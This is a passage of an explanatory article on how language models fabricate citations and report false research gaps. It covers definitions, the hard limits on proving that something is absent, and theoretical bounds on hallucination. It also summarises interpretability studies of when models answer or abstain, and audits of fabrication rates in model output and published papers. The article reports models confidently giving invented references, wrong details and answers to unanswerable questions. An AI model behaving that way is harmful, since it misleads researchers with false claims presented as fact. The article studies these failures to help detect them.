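# Invented citations and invented research gaps: how language models fail at literature analysis, and how the failures are checked

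## What counts as an invented citation or an invented gap?

Literature analysis means finding the publications on a question, summarising them, working out what they leave open and choosing a method for the next study. Many researchers now hand parts of this work to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The models are fast and often useful, but they sometimes cite works that don't exist, or report that nobody has studied a question when somebody has. Invented references alone led the chairs of ICLR 2026, a large machine-learning conference, to queue more than 600 submissions for rejection without review, as Li, Lin and Ma report in *Source or It Didn't Happen* (2026).

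### Models, training and hallucination

A language model is a large neural network that assigns a probability to each possible next word of a text, given the words before it. It writes by picking a likely next word, adding it to the text and repeating. Developers first pretrain the network on a huge body of text, so that its probabilities come to match the patterns in that text. They then adjust it in post-training, using human ratings and graded exercises among other things, so that it follows instructions and makes fewer mistakes.

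*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) defines hallucinations as overconfident, plausible falsehoods. It also mentions a common alternative definition: text with no basis in the training data or the user's prompt. The two definitions classify some citations differently. If a model repeats a wrong publication year from a bibliography in its training data, the error can be a hallucination only under the first definition. If the model guesses the year and happens to be right, the citation is a hallucination only under the second. Citation checkers judge whether a reference is accurate, because they can compare it with a catalogue but usually cannot tell where the model got it.

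Kalai and colleagues use an older distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations. Intrinsic hallucinations contradict the prompt, as when a model falsely summarizes a paper that the user pasted in. Extrinsic ones contradict the training data or the outside world, as when a model cites a paper that nobody wrote.

Retrieval means searching a collection and placing the results in the model's input before it answers. Grounding means tying the model's statements to documents that it has received or retrieved. Retrieval does not guarantee grounding, because a model can have ten relevant papers in its input and still write a sentence that none of them supports. Abstention means declining to answer, or saying that the evidence does not settle the question. Some questions call for abstention however good the model is. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models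 for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, give the example of a birthday that no public source lists.

### Six errors

Take a made-up case, in which every author, paper and finding is fictitious. A student asks a model to review the research on wind-turbine noise and barn owls. The model can go wrong in at least these ways:

- A *fabricated reference* is a citation to a work that does not exist. The model cites "Varga and Lindqvist (2017), Turbine noise and brood size in barn owls". There is no such paper.
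- A *corrupted reference* is a citation to a real work with wrong authors, title, year or identifier. Okoro published a paper on owl roosts near turbines in 2016. The model gets the title right, dates the paper to 2019 and adds a co-author.
- An *unsupported citation* is a citation to a real work that does not say what the model cites it for. The model gives every detail of Okoro's paper correctly, and cites it for the claim that noise lowers breeding success. Okoro counted roosting owls and never looked at a nest.
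- An *answer to an unanswerable question* is an error of a different kind. A question is unanswerable if nobody can get the answer from the available evidence, or if it rests on a false premise. The student asks how many months of life turbine noise costs an owl. No one has followed individual owls for long enough to say, and the model replies "about seven". (The false-premise version would be to ask why Okoro withdrew the 2016 paper, when Okoro did no such thing.)
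- A *false gap* is a reported research gap that earlier work has already filled, where a research gap is a question or method that the existing literature has not addressed. The model writes that no study has compared owl breeding before and after a wind farm opened. A county ecologist published exactly that in 2009, under the title "Acoustic disturbance of raptors".
- A *known method offered as new* is the counterpart of a false gap when the model makes proposals. It suggests switching the turbines off on alternate nights and recording the owls' calls, and describes the design as novel. Bat researchers have used it for twenty years under another name.

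The difference between a corrupted reference and a fabricated one can be a matter of degree. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) treats them as two distinct failures, a real paper with the wrong details and a paper that does not exist. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) uses a graded scale instead, scoring each reference it could not verify by its resemblance to the closest entry in a database of publications. Scores of 65 to 79, just short of a confirmed match, are labelled "probable real", 50 to 64 "near miss", 30 to 49 "distant chimera", and below 30 "fabrication". The original title is still recognisable if a model changes one word, but if only two words remain, there may be no fact of the matter about which paper the model was distorting. The boundary therefore depends on where someone sets the threshold.

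Other researchers merge the two categories. Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CiteAudit*, a test set for citation checkers, compare five fields of a reference with the authoritative record and multiply the results:

S = I(title) × I(authors) × I(identifier) × I(venue) × I(year)

Each factor is 1 if the field agrees with the record and 0 if it does not, so a single wrong field makes the product zero and the verdict "fake". The matching rules are strict about titles, but they allow variant forms of author names and a difference in year between a preprint and its published version. Capitalisation and missing page numbers do not matter. Even with these allowances, a citation of Okoro's paper with an extra co-author gets the same verdict as a citation of the non-existent paper by Varga and Lindqvist.

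Li and colleagues object to two-way verdicts of this kind, and sort references into real, potential and hallucinated. The potential category, which seems reasonable to have, covers cases such as an author's nickname, a blog post that no bibliographic index covers, or a page number that no public source records. But they still classify a reference to a real paper with the wrong year as hallucinated, with a code for the incorrect field. A published "hallucination rate" therefore means little unless the reader knows which errors it counts. These errors also need different remedies, because an author can correct a corrupted reference in a minute, whereas removing a fabricated one leaves a claim without support.

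None of these schemes covers unsupported citations. Li and colleagues call the match between a reference and a real publication bibliographic integrity, which is one part of a broader citation integrity. The reference to Okoro's paper in the third example would pass every field comparison, so a person or program has to read the paper to catch the error.

### Why existence is easier to check than absence

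"Okoro's paper exists" is an existential statement, which is true if at least one thing fits a certain description. "Nobody has compared owl breeding before and after a wind farm opened" is a universal statement about every publication there has ever been. This logical difference is familiar in the philosophy of science. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* illustrates it by noting that failing to see a unicorn in one place does not establish that there are none elsewhere, and that no number of white swans conclusively verifies that all swans are white.

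One record is enough to confirm that a paper exists. An *absence claim* says that no work of a given kind exists. One record can refute it, but a search can never fully confirm it. Every reported gap, such as "nobody has studied this", is an absence claim. So is "this method is new", since it means that no earlier work describes the method. "The literature cannot answer this question" is also an absence claim, so even an abstention can be wrong.

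Calling a reference fabricated, like claiming a research gap, is a claim that something doesn't exist. Shi and colleagues count a reference as hallucinated if "no authoritative scholarly source can be found" to match its essential fields. Strictly speaking, a checker can therefore prove that a reference is real but never that it is fake.

In practice, a citation is much easier to check than a claimed gap, because it names a journal, a year and perhaps a volume and page, and anyone can open that volume and look. The work that fills a supposed gap is harder to find, since it may use different vocabulary, belong to another discipline, or deal with the matter in two paragraphs of a thesis about something else.

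A little probability makes the difference concrete. Let *p* be the probability, before any search, that a matching work exists, and let *r* be the probability that the search finds it if it does. After a search that finds nothing, the probability that the work exists anyway is

p(1 − r) / (1 − pr)

Put *p* at one half in both cases. For a citation with a full set of details, *r* might be 0.98, and an empty search leaves a 2% chance that the paper exists. For a gap, *r* might be 0.6, and the same empty result leaves a 29% chance that somebody has already done the work. (These values of *p* and *r* are illustrations, not measurements.)

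The quantity behind *r* is *search recall*, the share of relevant existing works that a search finds. If five papers fill a supposed gap and a search has an independent 60% chance of finding each, it misses all five only about 1% of the time. Independence is a generous assumption, because a search with the wrong keywords tends to miss all five. The dangerous false gaps are those filled by a single obscure paper, or by a whole literature under a name the searcher does not know.

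Nobody can measure recall directly on the open literature, because that would take a complete list of the relevant works, which is what the search is meant to produce. The lack of such a list affects how much work a check takes, as well as how certain its result is. A check on a real reference can end at the first match. The checker that Li and colleagues built searches a cache of known papers, then any links in the reference, then scholarly databases, then the open web, and stops as soon as the evidence supports a verdict of "real". A fabricated reference has to go through all four stages. A search for work that fills a gap has no set last stage, so it ends when the searcher runs out of time or patience.

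*A framework to streamline the process of systems modeling* (2011), which includes advice on writing up research, defines a gap as an area where no previous information is available. It advises researchers to search for the gap itself, expect to find nothing, and then widen the search until they reach the literature on its border. The wider search also helps show whether the keywords and databases suit the area. Finding many papers just outside the gap is some evidence that they do. If nothing turns up nearby, a bad search is the more likely explanation.

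A claim that no research exists on a question can also go out of date, whereas a verified reference normally stays verified. A gap that was open in March may have been filled by June, possibly by a paper that the databases have not indexed yet.

Missing an existing paper in a search causes opposite errors when checking citations and when checking whether ideas are new. When a citation checker fails to find a real paper, it wrongly flags an honest author's reference as invented. This is a false alarm, and the *false alarm rate* is the share of sound items (real references or new ideas) that a check wrongly rejects. A *novelty check* is the step in an automated research system that accepts or rejects an idea by comparing it with earlier work. When it fails to find an existing paper, it accepts an old idea as new. Its false alarms occur when the search finds a paper that merely resembles the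 idea and the system treats the two as the same. A *novelty judge*, a language model that decides whether an idea is new or which of two ideas is newer, often makes this comparison. Better search therefore helps both kinds of check, but it cannot correct a novelty judge's poor comparisons.

### Three senses of "gap"

People use "gap" for at least three things, and the evidence for each is different.

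Authors sometimes state a gap explicitly. *GAPMAP* (Salem, White and colleagues, 2025), a study of knowledge gaps in biomedical papers, calls this an explicit gap. Typical signs are phrases such as "remains unknown", or a sentence saying that no randomised trial has tested a given therapy in a given condition. When a model reports a stated gap, there are two claims to check. The first is that the authors stated it, which a reader can check in the paper. The second is that the gap still exists, which is an absence claim and gets weaker with every year since publication.

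A gap can also follow from several findings even if nobody has stated it. Salem and colleagues call these implicit gaps and describe three forms: a chain of claims with a link missing, a result from a narrow setting whose wider application is doubtful, and conflicting findings that no experiment has reconciled. In one example, a compound improves a biomarker in mice, but that biomarker correlates poorly with clinical outcomes in humans. The inferred gap is that nobody knows whether the compound helps patients. Salem and colleagues ask models to lay out such inferences as a claim, the grounds for it, and a warrant, which is the general reason why the grounds support the claim. This makes the reasoning much easier to inspect, but the inferred gap can still be wrong, because both premises can be true while a third paper, outside the model's input, reports a trial of the compound in patients.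 Salem and colleagues treat these inferences as defeasible, meaning that further information can overturn them.

In the weakest sense, a gap is work missing from the collection someone searched. *Novelty-Aware Agentic Retrieval* (Han, 2026) describes a system that sorts retrieved papers into a table, with research problems as rows and families of methods as columns, and reports the empty cells as candidate gaps. The system searches only a collection of 100 papers, and Han warns against reading an empty cell as a definitive claim about the broader literature.

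If twenty papers fill one cell each in a table of ten problems and ten methods, at least eighty cells stay empty, even if papers outside the twenty cover those combinations. Some will be empty because the combination makes no sense.

Reading all 100 papers in a fixed collection can settle whether something is absent from it. The mistake is to extend that finding beyond the collection. Doing so relies on what database designers call the closed-world assumption, that anything missing from the database is false. The assumption is reasonable for an airline's list of its own flights, which is complete, but not for a set of search results. If a model retrieves twenty papers on owls and finds no before-and-after study among them, it can justifiably write "none of these twenty papers makes the comparison". The claim "no study has made the comparison" needs a far wider search, and even then it stays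 provisional.

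## Why does a model produce a reference that does not exist?

In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. ChatGPT answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning". DeepSeek and Llama each gave a different title, and the three answers also differed on the university and the year. All three titles and all three years were wrong. Each title would suit a computer scientist who studies learning algorithms, as Kalai does, so the models could produce a plausible title for his dissertation even though they could not produce the real one.

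Much of a reference follows patterns that a model can learn from other references, such as how titles in a field sound or which journals publish on owls. The rest is arbitrary, such as the page a paper starts on, which a model can't infer from anything else about the paper.

### A lower bound on errors

Kalai and colleagues make this precise by comparing two tasks, writing texts and judging them. In the judging task, which they call "Is it valid?", a classifier sees a text and labels it as valid or as an error. Half of the test items are true texts from the same source as the training data. The other half are errors, picked at random from all plausible errors. Any language model can take this test, because it assigns a probability to every text: the rule is to label a text valid if its probability exceeds a threshold, and an error otherwise. A model that does badly at judging must then also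 write many errors:

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

- V is the set of valid texts and E the set of plausible texts that contain an error. |V| and |E| are the numbers of texts in each.
- err is the probability that a text written by the model belongs to E.
- err_iiv is the share of test items that the model misclassifies when the threshold is 1/|E|.
- δ is the calibration term. Take all the texts to which the model gives a probability above 1/|E|, and add up those probabilities. Then add up the true probabilities of the same texts in the source of the training data. δ is the absolute difference between the two sums.

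The classifier can make two kinds of mistake. It accepts an error if the model gives that error a probability above the threshold, 1/|E|. Each error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, so the accepted errors add at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv. The classifier rejects a valid text if its probability is at or below the threshold. Suppose the rejected valid texts make up a share *q* of the training source, and so *q*/2 of the test. By the definition of δ, the model gives at least *q* − δ of its total probability to texts at or below the threshold. At most |V| of these texts are valid, and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so valid texts take up at most |V|/|E| of that total. The rest goes to errors. Adding the two contributions to err gives the bound.

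The subtracted terms are usually small. Each birthday has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so |V|/|E| is about 0.3%, leaving aside abstentions, which also count as valid. The ratio should be smaller still for references, because a title can be combined with many wrong authors, years and journals. Pretraining also tends to make δ small. If the model gave too much or too little probability to the texts above the threshold, scaling those probabilities would improve its predictions, and training would push the model toward that correction. With a misclassification rate of 10% and a δ of 1%, at least 18.7% of a model's statements about birthdays would be wrong.

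The theorem assumes that the training text contains no errors, and Kalai and colleagues expect higher error rates with real text. A model can still avoid errors by answering everything with "I don't know", and it satisfies the bound because its δ is very large.

### Facts seen once

Judging is hardest where there is no pattern to learn. Kalai and colleagues model this case with questions that each have one correct answer, drawn at random and independently of the other answers. They define the *singleton rate* as the number of questions answered exactly once in the training data, divided by the number *N* of training examples. With a probability of at least 99%, a model's error rate is at least the singleton rate minus δ and two corrections. The first correction is 2 divided by the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. The second is (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N*, which is about 12 percentage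 points for a million examples and 1.5 points for a hundred million.

The singleton rate, the share of facts that appear only once in the training text, matters because it estimates what share of questions will concern facts that never appeared there. The idea goes back to an estimator devised by Alan Turing. If a birdwatcher records 200 birds, and 20 of them belong to species that appear only once in the notebook, the chance that the next bird is a new species is roughly 20 in 200. A calibrated model answers questions about unseen facts roughly as often as the training text answers questions of that kind, so it has to guess.

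Suppose that 30% of the mentions of bibliographic facts in a training text are of facts that appear exactly once, which is a singleton rate of 30%. A pretrained model should then err on at least about 30% of bibliographic facts, or 28% after the correction for a hundred million examples. If a text mentions one paper seventy times and thirty other papers once each, its singleton rate is also 30%, although 30 of the 31 papers appear only once.

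The 30% is only a supposition, and Kalai and colleagues expect a low singleton rate for publications. Researchers advertise their work, so a typical paper appears on a personal web page, in a CV, on a preprint server and in other papers' reference lists. Yet invented references are among the best-known hallucinations. They suggest that a neural network may store titles poorly compared with a database. Their extreme example of a poor model predicts each word from the previous two. After "She lost it and was completely out of", its input is only "out of", which doesn't determine whether "her mind" or "his mind" comes next. On an even mix of sentences about men and women, it errs at least half the time, however much text it was trained on. It is a conjecture that something similar explains invented references, but the once-seen result can't be the full explanation.

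The assumption of random, independent answers doesn't fit references well either. A model that has read three of Okoro's papers on owls has a decent chance of guessing the journal of the fourth. For details like the journal, its error rate can be lower than the theorem's minimum. Its wrong guesses look plausible because they follow the same patterns.

The basic relationship holds in simulations. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, varied the share of facts that appeared only once in artificial training data. The hallucination rate rose with that share, roughly in a straight line from about zero. They also deliberately worsened the model's calibration by giving extra weight to 312 examples, about 6% of the data. In some cases this halved the hallucination rate, as expected if a model can trade calibration for accuracy.

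The largest gap between the theorem and practice is that the theorem covers pretrained models, while people mostly use models that have been through post-training. Post-training can teach a model to abstain, which is why Kalai and colleagues deny that hallucinations are inevitable, although scoring that rewards guessing works against it. But teaching a model to abstain does not give it a better memory for papers. Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, had nine open models write 108,000 references from memory on fifty computer-science topics. One pretrained model got 32% of titles and 10% of author lists right when it wrote fifteen references at a time. Its post-trained version got 34% and 9%. Some further training even does damage. A 14-billion-parameter model that developers had trained to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 got 11% of titles right, against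 29% for an ordinary post-trained model of the same family and size. (Parameters are the adjustable numbers that training sets, and their count is the usual measure of a model's size.)

### Famous papers and obscure ones

If repetition in the training text drives recall, models should reproduce famous papers more accurately than obscure ones. Niimi (2025), in *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation*, tested this on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, using Google Scholar citation counts as a stand-in for repetition. Without search, the model named five recent papers on each of twenty computer-science topics. Niimi checked all 100 references by hand. Fifteen were right in every detail, 68 were corrupted, and 17 were fabricated, according to a longer analysis of the same data, *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (Niimi, 2025).

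For the references to real papers, Niimi measured how closely each generated record resembled the true one, and found a correlation of 0.75 between this similarity and the logarithm of the citation count. Ten times as many citations went with a rise of about 0.2 in similarity, where 1 is a perfect match. References above the median of 818 citations also scored higher for accuracy, averaging 1.25 on a scale from 0 to 2, compared with 0.73 for those below it. This second comparison deserves little weight because it includes the 17 fabricated references, which presumably all fell in the lower group, since a paper that does not exist has no citations.

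Niimi also derives two thresholds from the data. Memorisation begins to replace guesswork at about 90 citations, and recall becomes nearly verbatim at about 1,250. The second number is the citation count of the least-cited paper in a cluster of near-perfect records, and GPT-4.1 still made mistakes with papers far above it. The 2020 paper that introduced retrieval-augmented generation had 12,218 citations, but the model got its year, venue and last author wrong. So it is probably best to rely on the correlation and not on the thresholds.

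Some parts of a reference are harder for models to recall than others. In Niimi's data, accuracy on titles and first authors starts rising at fairly low citation counts, while accuracy on co-authors and journal names stays near zero until a paper has about 1,000 citations. Models see full author lists less often because people write them out almost only in reference lists. None of the nine models Chen and colleagues tested got more than 14% of author lists right when writing fifteen references at a time.

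The two studies have different findings about publication years. Chen and colleagues found that models got the year right about as often as the title. Niimi found no relation between a paper's citation count and whether the model got its year right, and suggests that GPT-4.1 infers a plausible year from the period when a topic was active. Another possible explanation is Niimi's prompt, which asked for recent papers and included a sample record dated 2023. In all four of the errors that Niimi prints in full, the model changed an older paper's year to 2023.

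*GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of hallucinated references rises with the publication year the model gives, from 28% for 2000 to 99% for 2025. Recent papers have had less time to collect mentions, and those published after a model's training data ended have none in that data. Chen and colleagues also found that the first two references in an answer are the most accurate and that quality falls sharply after that, as if the models listed the papers they remember best first.

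All of this evidence is indirect. Famous papers differ from obscure ones in other ways, such as how often people discuss their contents. A direct test would count how often each record occurs in GPT-4.1's training text, but Niimi could not do that because OpenAI has not released it.

When a model cannot recall a reference, it often blends parts of real ones. Asked for papers on RFM analysis, a method of ranking customers by how recently, how often and how much they buy, GPT-4.1 cited a 2010 article by Chitturi, Raghunathan and two others. Niimi found that the article does not exist, although the two surnames belong to real marketing researchers, the title begins like that of a real paper, and the journal is real. Models can also blend famous papers, because some of these resemble each other. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues published "Generative adversarial nets" in 2014 and "Generative adversarial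 networks" in 2020. GPT-4.1 produced a reference with their names, a title close to both, and a subtitle that would suit a survey article.

### Asking twice

If a fabricated reference is a guess, then asking again should often produce a different guess. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, with the instruction to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. (The birthday is in autumn.)

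Agrawal, Suzgun, Mackey and Kalai applied this idea to references in a 2024 paper on whether language models can recognise their own hallucinated references. Kalai and colleagues cite it for the point that inconsistent answers to related questions can expose a hallucination. For example, someone who suspects the fictitious "Turbine noise and brood size in barn owls" can ask the model who wrote it in five separate conversations. The names should stay the same if the model has memorised a real record, and vary if it is making them up.

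Xu and colleagues gave models the same request repeatedly and recorded which references they returned. On their stability score, valid references averaged up to 0.58 and hallucinated ones at most 0.23. The references that recurred most were to landmark papers, such as the one on U-Net, a neural network for segmenting images.

The difference is large, but it wouldn't reliably show whether a paper exists. Models recall author lists worse than any other field in a reference, so the names will also vary for many real papers that are rarely cited. A model can also repeat the same wrong answer, particularly when that answer is much more likely than other wrong answers.

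### A name the model recognises

None of this explains why the model answers at all when it could say that it doesn't know. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives part of the explanation. It describes an attempt to follow the computation inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model the company released in 2024. The researchers looked for *features*, patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognisable concepts, and worked out how they strengthen or suppress one another.

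"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" describes a group of "can't answer" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku that are active by default. When someone asks which sport Michael Jordan plays, features for known people and known answers suppress this default, and the model answers. When the question is about Michael Batkin, a name the model does not recognise, nothing suppresses the default and the model declines. When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features during the Batkin question, the model replied that Batkin plays chess.

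The same error can occur without any interference. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he did not write. When asked about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher, it said that it could not name a paper with confidence. Several of the "known answer" features were active for Karpathy, though more weakly than for Jordan, and when the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, the model declined to name a paper for him too. Apparently the model recognised Karpathy's name, which switched off its default of declining, but could not recall a paper he had written. If this holds in general, the riskiest requests are about people and topics that a model recognises but whose bibliographies it has not memorised.

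Anthropic says that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts, and that analysing a few dozen words takes hours of human work. Some of the interventions needed far stronger activity than occurs naturally. Activating the "unknown name" features failed to make the model decline the question about Jordan.

A related signal exists in at least one other model. Ferrando and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found internal patterns in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model with two billion parameters, that track whether the model recognises an athlete or a film. A forum post, *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*, extends the result beyond English. In Arabic, the model confidently places the Eiffel Tower in Dubai, and steering the recognition features also works on this false answer. This suggests that a model can recognise a name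 and still associate false information with it.

### Answering against the evidence

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied the choice between answering and abstaining in ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They gave the models a mixture of answerable and unanswerable questions and looked at the scores for the first word of the reply, before the model had written anything. Some first words open an abstention, such as "Unsure", and the researchers treated all others as opening an answer. They defined a margin:

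Δ = (score of the best word that opens an answer) − (score of the best word that opens an abstention)

The model leans towards answering if Δ is zero or more. The sign of Δ matched what the model went on to do in 97.6% of cases. Δ tended to be lower for unanswerable questions, so the models contained some information about which questions were unanswerable. Even so, they leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions on average, from 11% for the best model to 41% for the worst.

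Δ is the sum of contributions from the model's components, which sit in layers that process the text one after another. Nguyen and colleagues attached an adjustable gate to each component and tuned the gates to separate answerable from unanswerable questions, once under pressure to open every gate and once under pressure to close every gate. The components whose gates stayed put despite this pressure form the *commit-abstain circuit*, a median of 5% of all components. Components that push the model toward answering are mostly in earlier layers, and the later ones that push it toward abstaining are often too weak to outweigh them. Amplifying the abstaining components up to threefold cut unsupported answers by about ten percentage points but raised needless abstentions by almost as much. Even when these components were amplified a thousandfold, the rate of unsupported answers remained well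 above zero.

A small classifier that read the activity of each circuit component separately was 12 percentage points more accurate than the sign of Δ at determining whether to answer. So the model loses some of the information about unanswerability when it adds the components' activity together.

In Anthropic's account of Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model declines by default and recognition removes that default. In these ten models, support for answering builds up first and abstention comes later as a correction. Both descriptions may be right, since the models and methods differ. In both, a signal against answering is present but does not prevent the answer.

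It is unclear whether the circuit is relevant to invented references, because Nguyen and colleagues tested no citation tasks and excluded wrong answers to answerable questions. If papers on owls and turbine noise exist, a request for them is answerable, and a model that responds with Varga and Lindqvist has made the kind of error the study excluded.

Chen and colleagues looked for signs of reference errors inside Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model with 32 billion parameters. They fed the model's references back into it and trained simple classifiers, called *probes*, to tell from its internal activity whether a given field, such as the authors or title, was wrong. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the probes scored between 0.81 and 0.92 on the field they were trained for, but only between 0.46 and 0.59 on any other field. A probe that detects wrong authors is therefore almost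 useless for detecting a wrong title. This suggests that the model has no general signal that a reference is fake, or at least none that a simple probe can find.

They also identified between 30 and 224 neurons for each citation field, out of 1.77 million, whose activity correlated with errors. Switching off the title neurons raised title accuracy from 76% to 83%, and switching off the author neurons raised author accuracy from 17.5% to 24%. Doing the same for years and venues lowered accuracy. Each condition covered only about 100 references, so a gain of six points is about six references. Amplifying the title neurons fourfold had a much clearer effect, reducing title accuracy to 5%.

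How much of this applies to the leading commercial models is hard to judge, because they are newer than the models in these studies and outsiders cannot inspect their internals. Nguyen and colleagues found the circuit again in two larger models, with 27 and 35 billion parameters, which is some evidence that it doesn't disappear with size. Exact figures, such as Niimi's thresholds, will surely differ in newer models, because a model with more capacity can memorise less famous papers. Famous papers will probably keep their advantage over obscure ones, since it comes from how often training text repeats things, which is much the same for every model trained on the public web.

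## How often do models fabricate references, and how many reach published papers?

Researchers have measured fabrication by asking models for references and looking them up, and by looking up the references in posted or published papers. The first method gives far higher rates. In a 2026 test of ten commercial models, 42% of the references could not be confirmed in databases. In a large audit of scientific papers, the estimated share of invented references in August 2025 was below 0.4% in three of four collections. Most references in papers don't come from a model, and authors check some of those that do.

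### Asking models for references

For *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, the engineer M.Z. Naser asked ten models for references in structural engineering, climate and environmental science, biomedicine and AI. Naser asked for "recent and influential" work in some prompts and "seminal and foundational" work in others. A program extracted 69,557 references from the answers, looked for each in the databases Crossref, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar, and scored the match out of 100. The title was worth 60 points, the authors 20 and the year 20. References scoring at least 80 counted as real and the rest as hallucinated.

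GPT-5-mini had the lowest hallucination rate, 11.4%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 the highest, 56.8%. GPT-5-mini improved on OpenAI's older GPT-4o-mini (45.3%), but Haiku 4.5 did worse than Anthropic's older Haiku 3.5 (48.8%). Larger models had lower rates than smaller ones in the same family. GPT-5-mini wrote about half as many references as most of its competitors, which may have lowered its rate, since the first references in an answer tend to be the most accurate.

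These rates don't measure fabrication exactly. A reference with the right title and year but entirely wrong authors gets 80 points, so it counts as real. A larger error is that real references can score below 80 and count as fabricated. Naser had GPT-4.1-mini search the web for 75 references from each of three score ranges. It judged 71 of those scoring between 65 and 79 to be real, along with 8 of those scoring lower and all 75 of those scoring higher. The true share of references to non-existent works is therefore probably somewhat lower than the rates above.

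All ten models did worse on recent work than on seminal work, as one would expect if they recall recent papers poorly. The size of the effect is unclear. Naser gives hallucination rates of 74.1% for recent work and 55.0% for seminal work, but both exceed the overall rate of 42%, which is impossible if the two categories together cover all the references.

Naser also put the same questions to the models without requesting references, and the program found no formal citations in the 3,030 answers. Naser concludes that the request causes the fabrication, and that models have no intrinsic tendency towards it. This is true, but a model that writes no references can't write a fake one, and it can still make unfounded claims. Davis and Mahmoud (2026), in *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, found a similar pattern in 36 academic-style documents from four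 systems, including Gemini 3 and ChatGPT 5.1. Stricter citation requirements were associated with more invalid references, while prompts without such requirements more often led to unsupported claims.

### Systems that search the web

Many people now get their references from systems that can search. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) checked the web addresses that such systems cite. When an address did not load, they looked for a copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. They called the address stale if there was a copy and hallucinated if there was none.

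Ten systems answered 100 research questions in English and Chinese, and between 3.0% and 13.3% of the web addresses they cited were hallucinated. The two deep research agents, which search and read in many steps and then write a long report, had a pooled rate of 10.7%, against 4.8% for the eight models that run a web search before answering.

Almost all of the difference in that comparison comes from one agent, so we can conclude little from it about deep research agents in general. Google's agent, built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, cited 113 addresses per question and hallucinated 13.3% of them. OpenAI's agent hallucinated 3.5%, a lower rate than six of the eight simpler systems had. Rao and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's agent may cite only pages that it has visited, but they could not check this from outside.

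In a larger set of 168,021 web addresses from three models, 8.2% did not load, either because the model had invented them or because they were out of date. The share ranged from 5.4% for business questions to 11.4% for theology. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had its worst result in healthcare and medicine, where 17.4% did not load. GPT-5.1 gave about four times as many addresses per question as Gemini 2.5 Pro, and its addresses failed to load at twice the rate.

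A hallucinated address doesn't always mean a fabricated reference, because a model can name a real paper but garble its address. It can also attach a working link to a paper that doesn't exist. Archives miss some pages, so a few of the addresses counted as hallucinated may once have worked. But the results show that search access had not eliminated invented citations in 2025 systems.

### How quickly the laboratory figures age

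Tests published from 2023 to 2025 found that between 19.9% and 91.4% of model-written references were hallucinated, depending on the model and the request. In the best-known test, Walters and Wilder (2023) checked 636 references in short literature reviews that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote on 42 topics. GPT-3.5 had fabricated 55% of its references and GPT-4 had fabricated 18%. In a later test on mental health, GPT-4o fabricated 6% of its references for major depression but 28% to 29% for less familiar conditions such as body dysmorphic disorder.

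Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, sent Walters and Wilder's prompts to recent models, including GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. These models rarely fabricated references, though some others in the panel of twenty still did. Queen and Zou class the 2023 finding as expired, meaning that the fitted effect has shrunk to a fifth of its original size or less. If they measure the effect as the fabrication rate, that rate has fallen from 55% to 11% or less.

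So the high rates in Naser's test probably don't describe the best models of late 2026. They may still describe the models many people use, since Naser's ten include several small, cheap ones. Also, an invented reference that someone copied from GPT-3.5 stays in the published paper after OpenAI has replaced the model.

### Counting the excess in 111 million references

In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 2.5 million papers from four collections to find out how many invented references get into papers. arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN hold preprints, which are papers that authors post without waiting for a journal's review, and PubMed Central holds journal articles.

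It would be easy to count every reference that no database contains, but many of those are real. Authors cite obscure reports, and software garbles titles when it reads them from a PDF. Zhao and colleagues therefore estimated how far the share of untraceable references had risen since language models came into use:

1. They extracted the references from each paper and searched for every title in an index built from Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex. This matched 95.1% of them.
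2. A small language model, GPT-4o-mini, removed entries that were unlikely to be academic references. That left 2.33% unmatched.
3. They extracted the remaining titles again, more carefully, and repeated the search. The unmatched share fell to 1.54%.
4. They looked up the rest in Google Scholar. A reference passed if there was a clearly matching record, or consistent evidence that several papers had cited a work with the same title.
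5. They tracked the share that remained unmatched over time. It was fairly stable until late 2022, so they treated that level as the rate of ordinary errors and counted only the excess above it.

Suppose that 1.0% of a collection's references were unmatched in 2021 and 1.4% in August 2025. (These two numbers are made up.) The estimate for August 2025 would be 0.4%, without any verdict on which references were the invented ones. The actual estimates were as follows:

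| Collection | Papers | References | Estimated rate, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv (physics, mathematics, computer science) | 1,465,145 | 44.1 million | 0.39% |
| bioRxiv (biology) | 261,928 | 21.2 million | 0.21% |
| SSRN (social sciences, law, humanities) | 421,698 | 26.8 million | 1.91% |
| PubMed Central (biomedicine, 10% sample) | 374,807 | 19.2 million | 0.27% |

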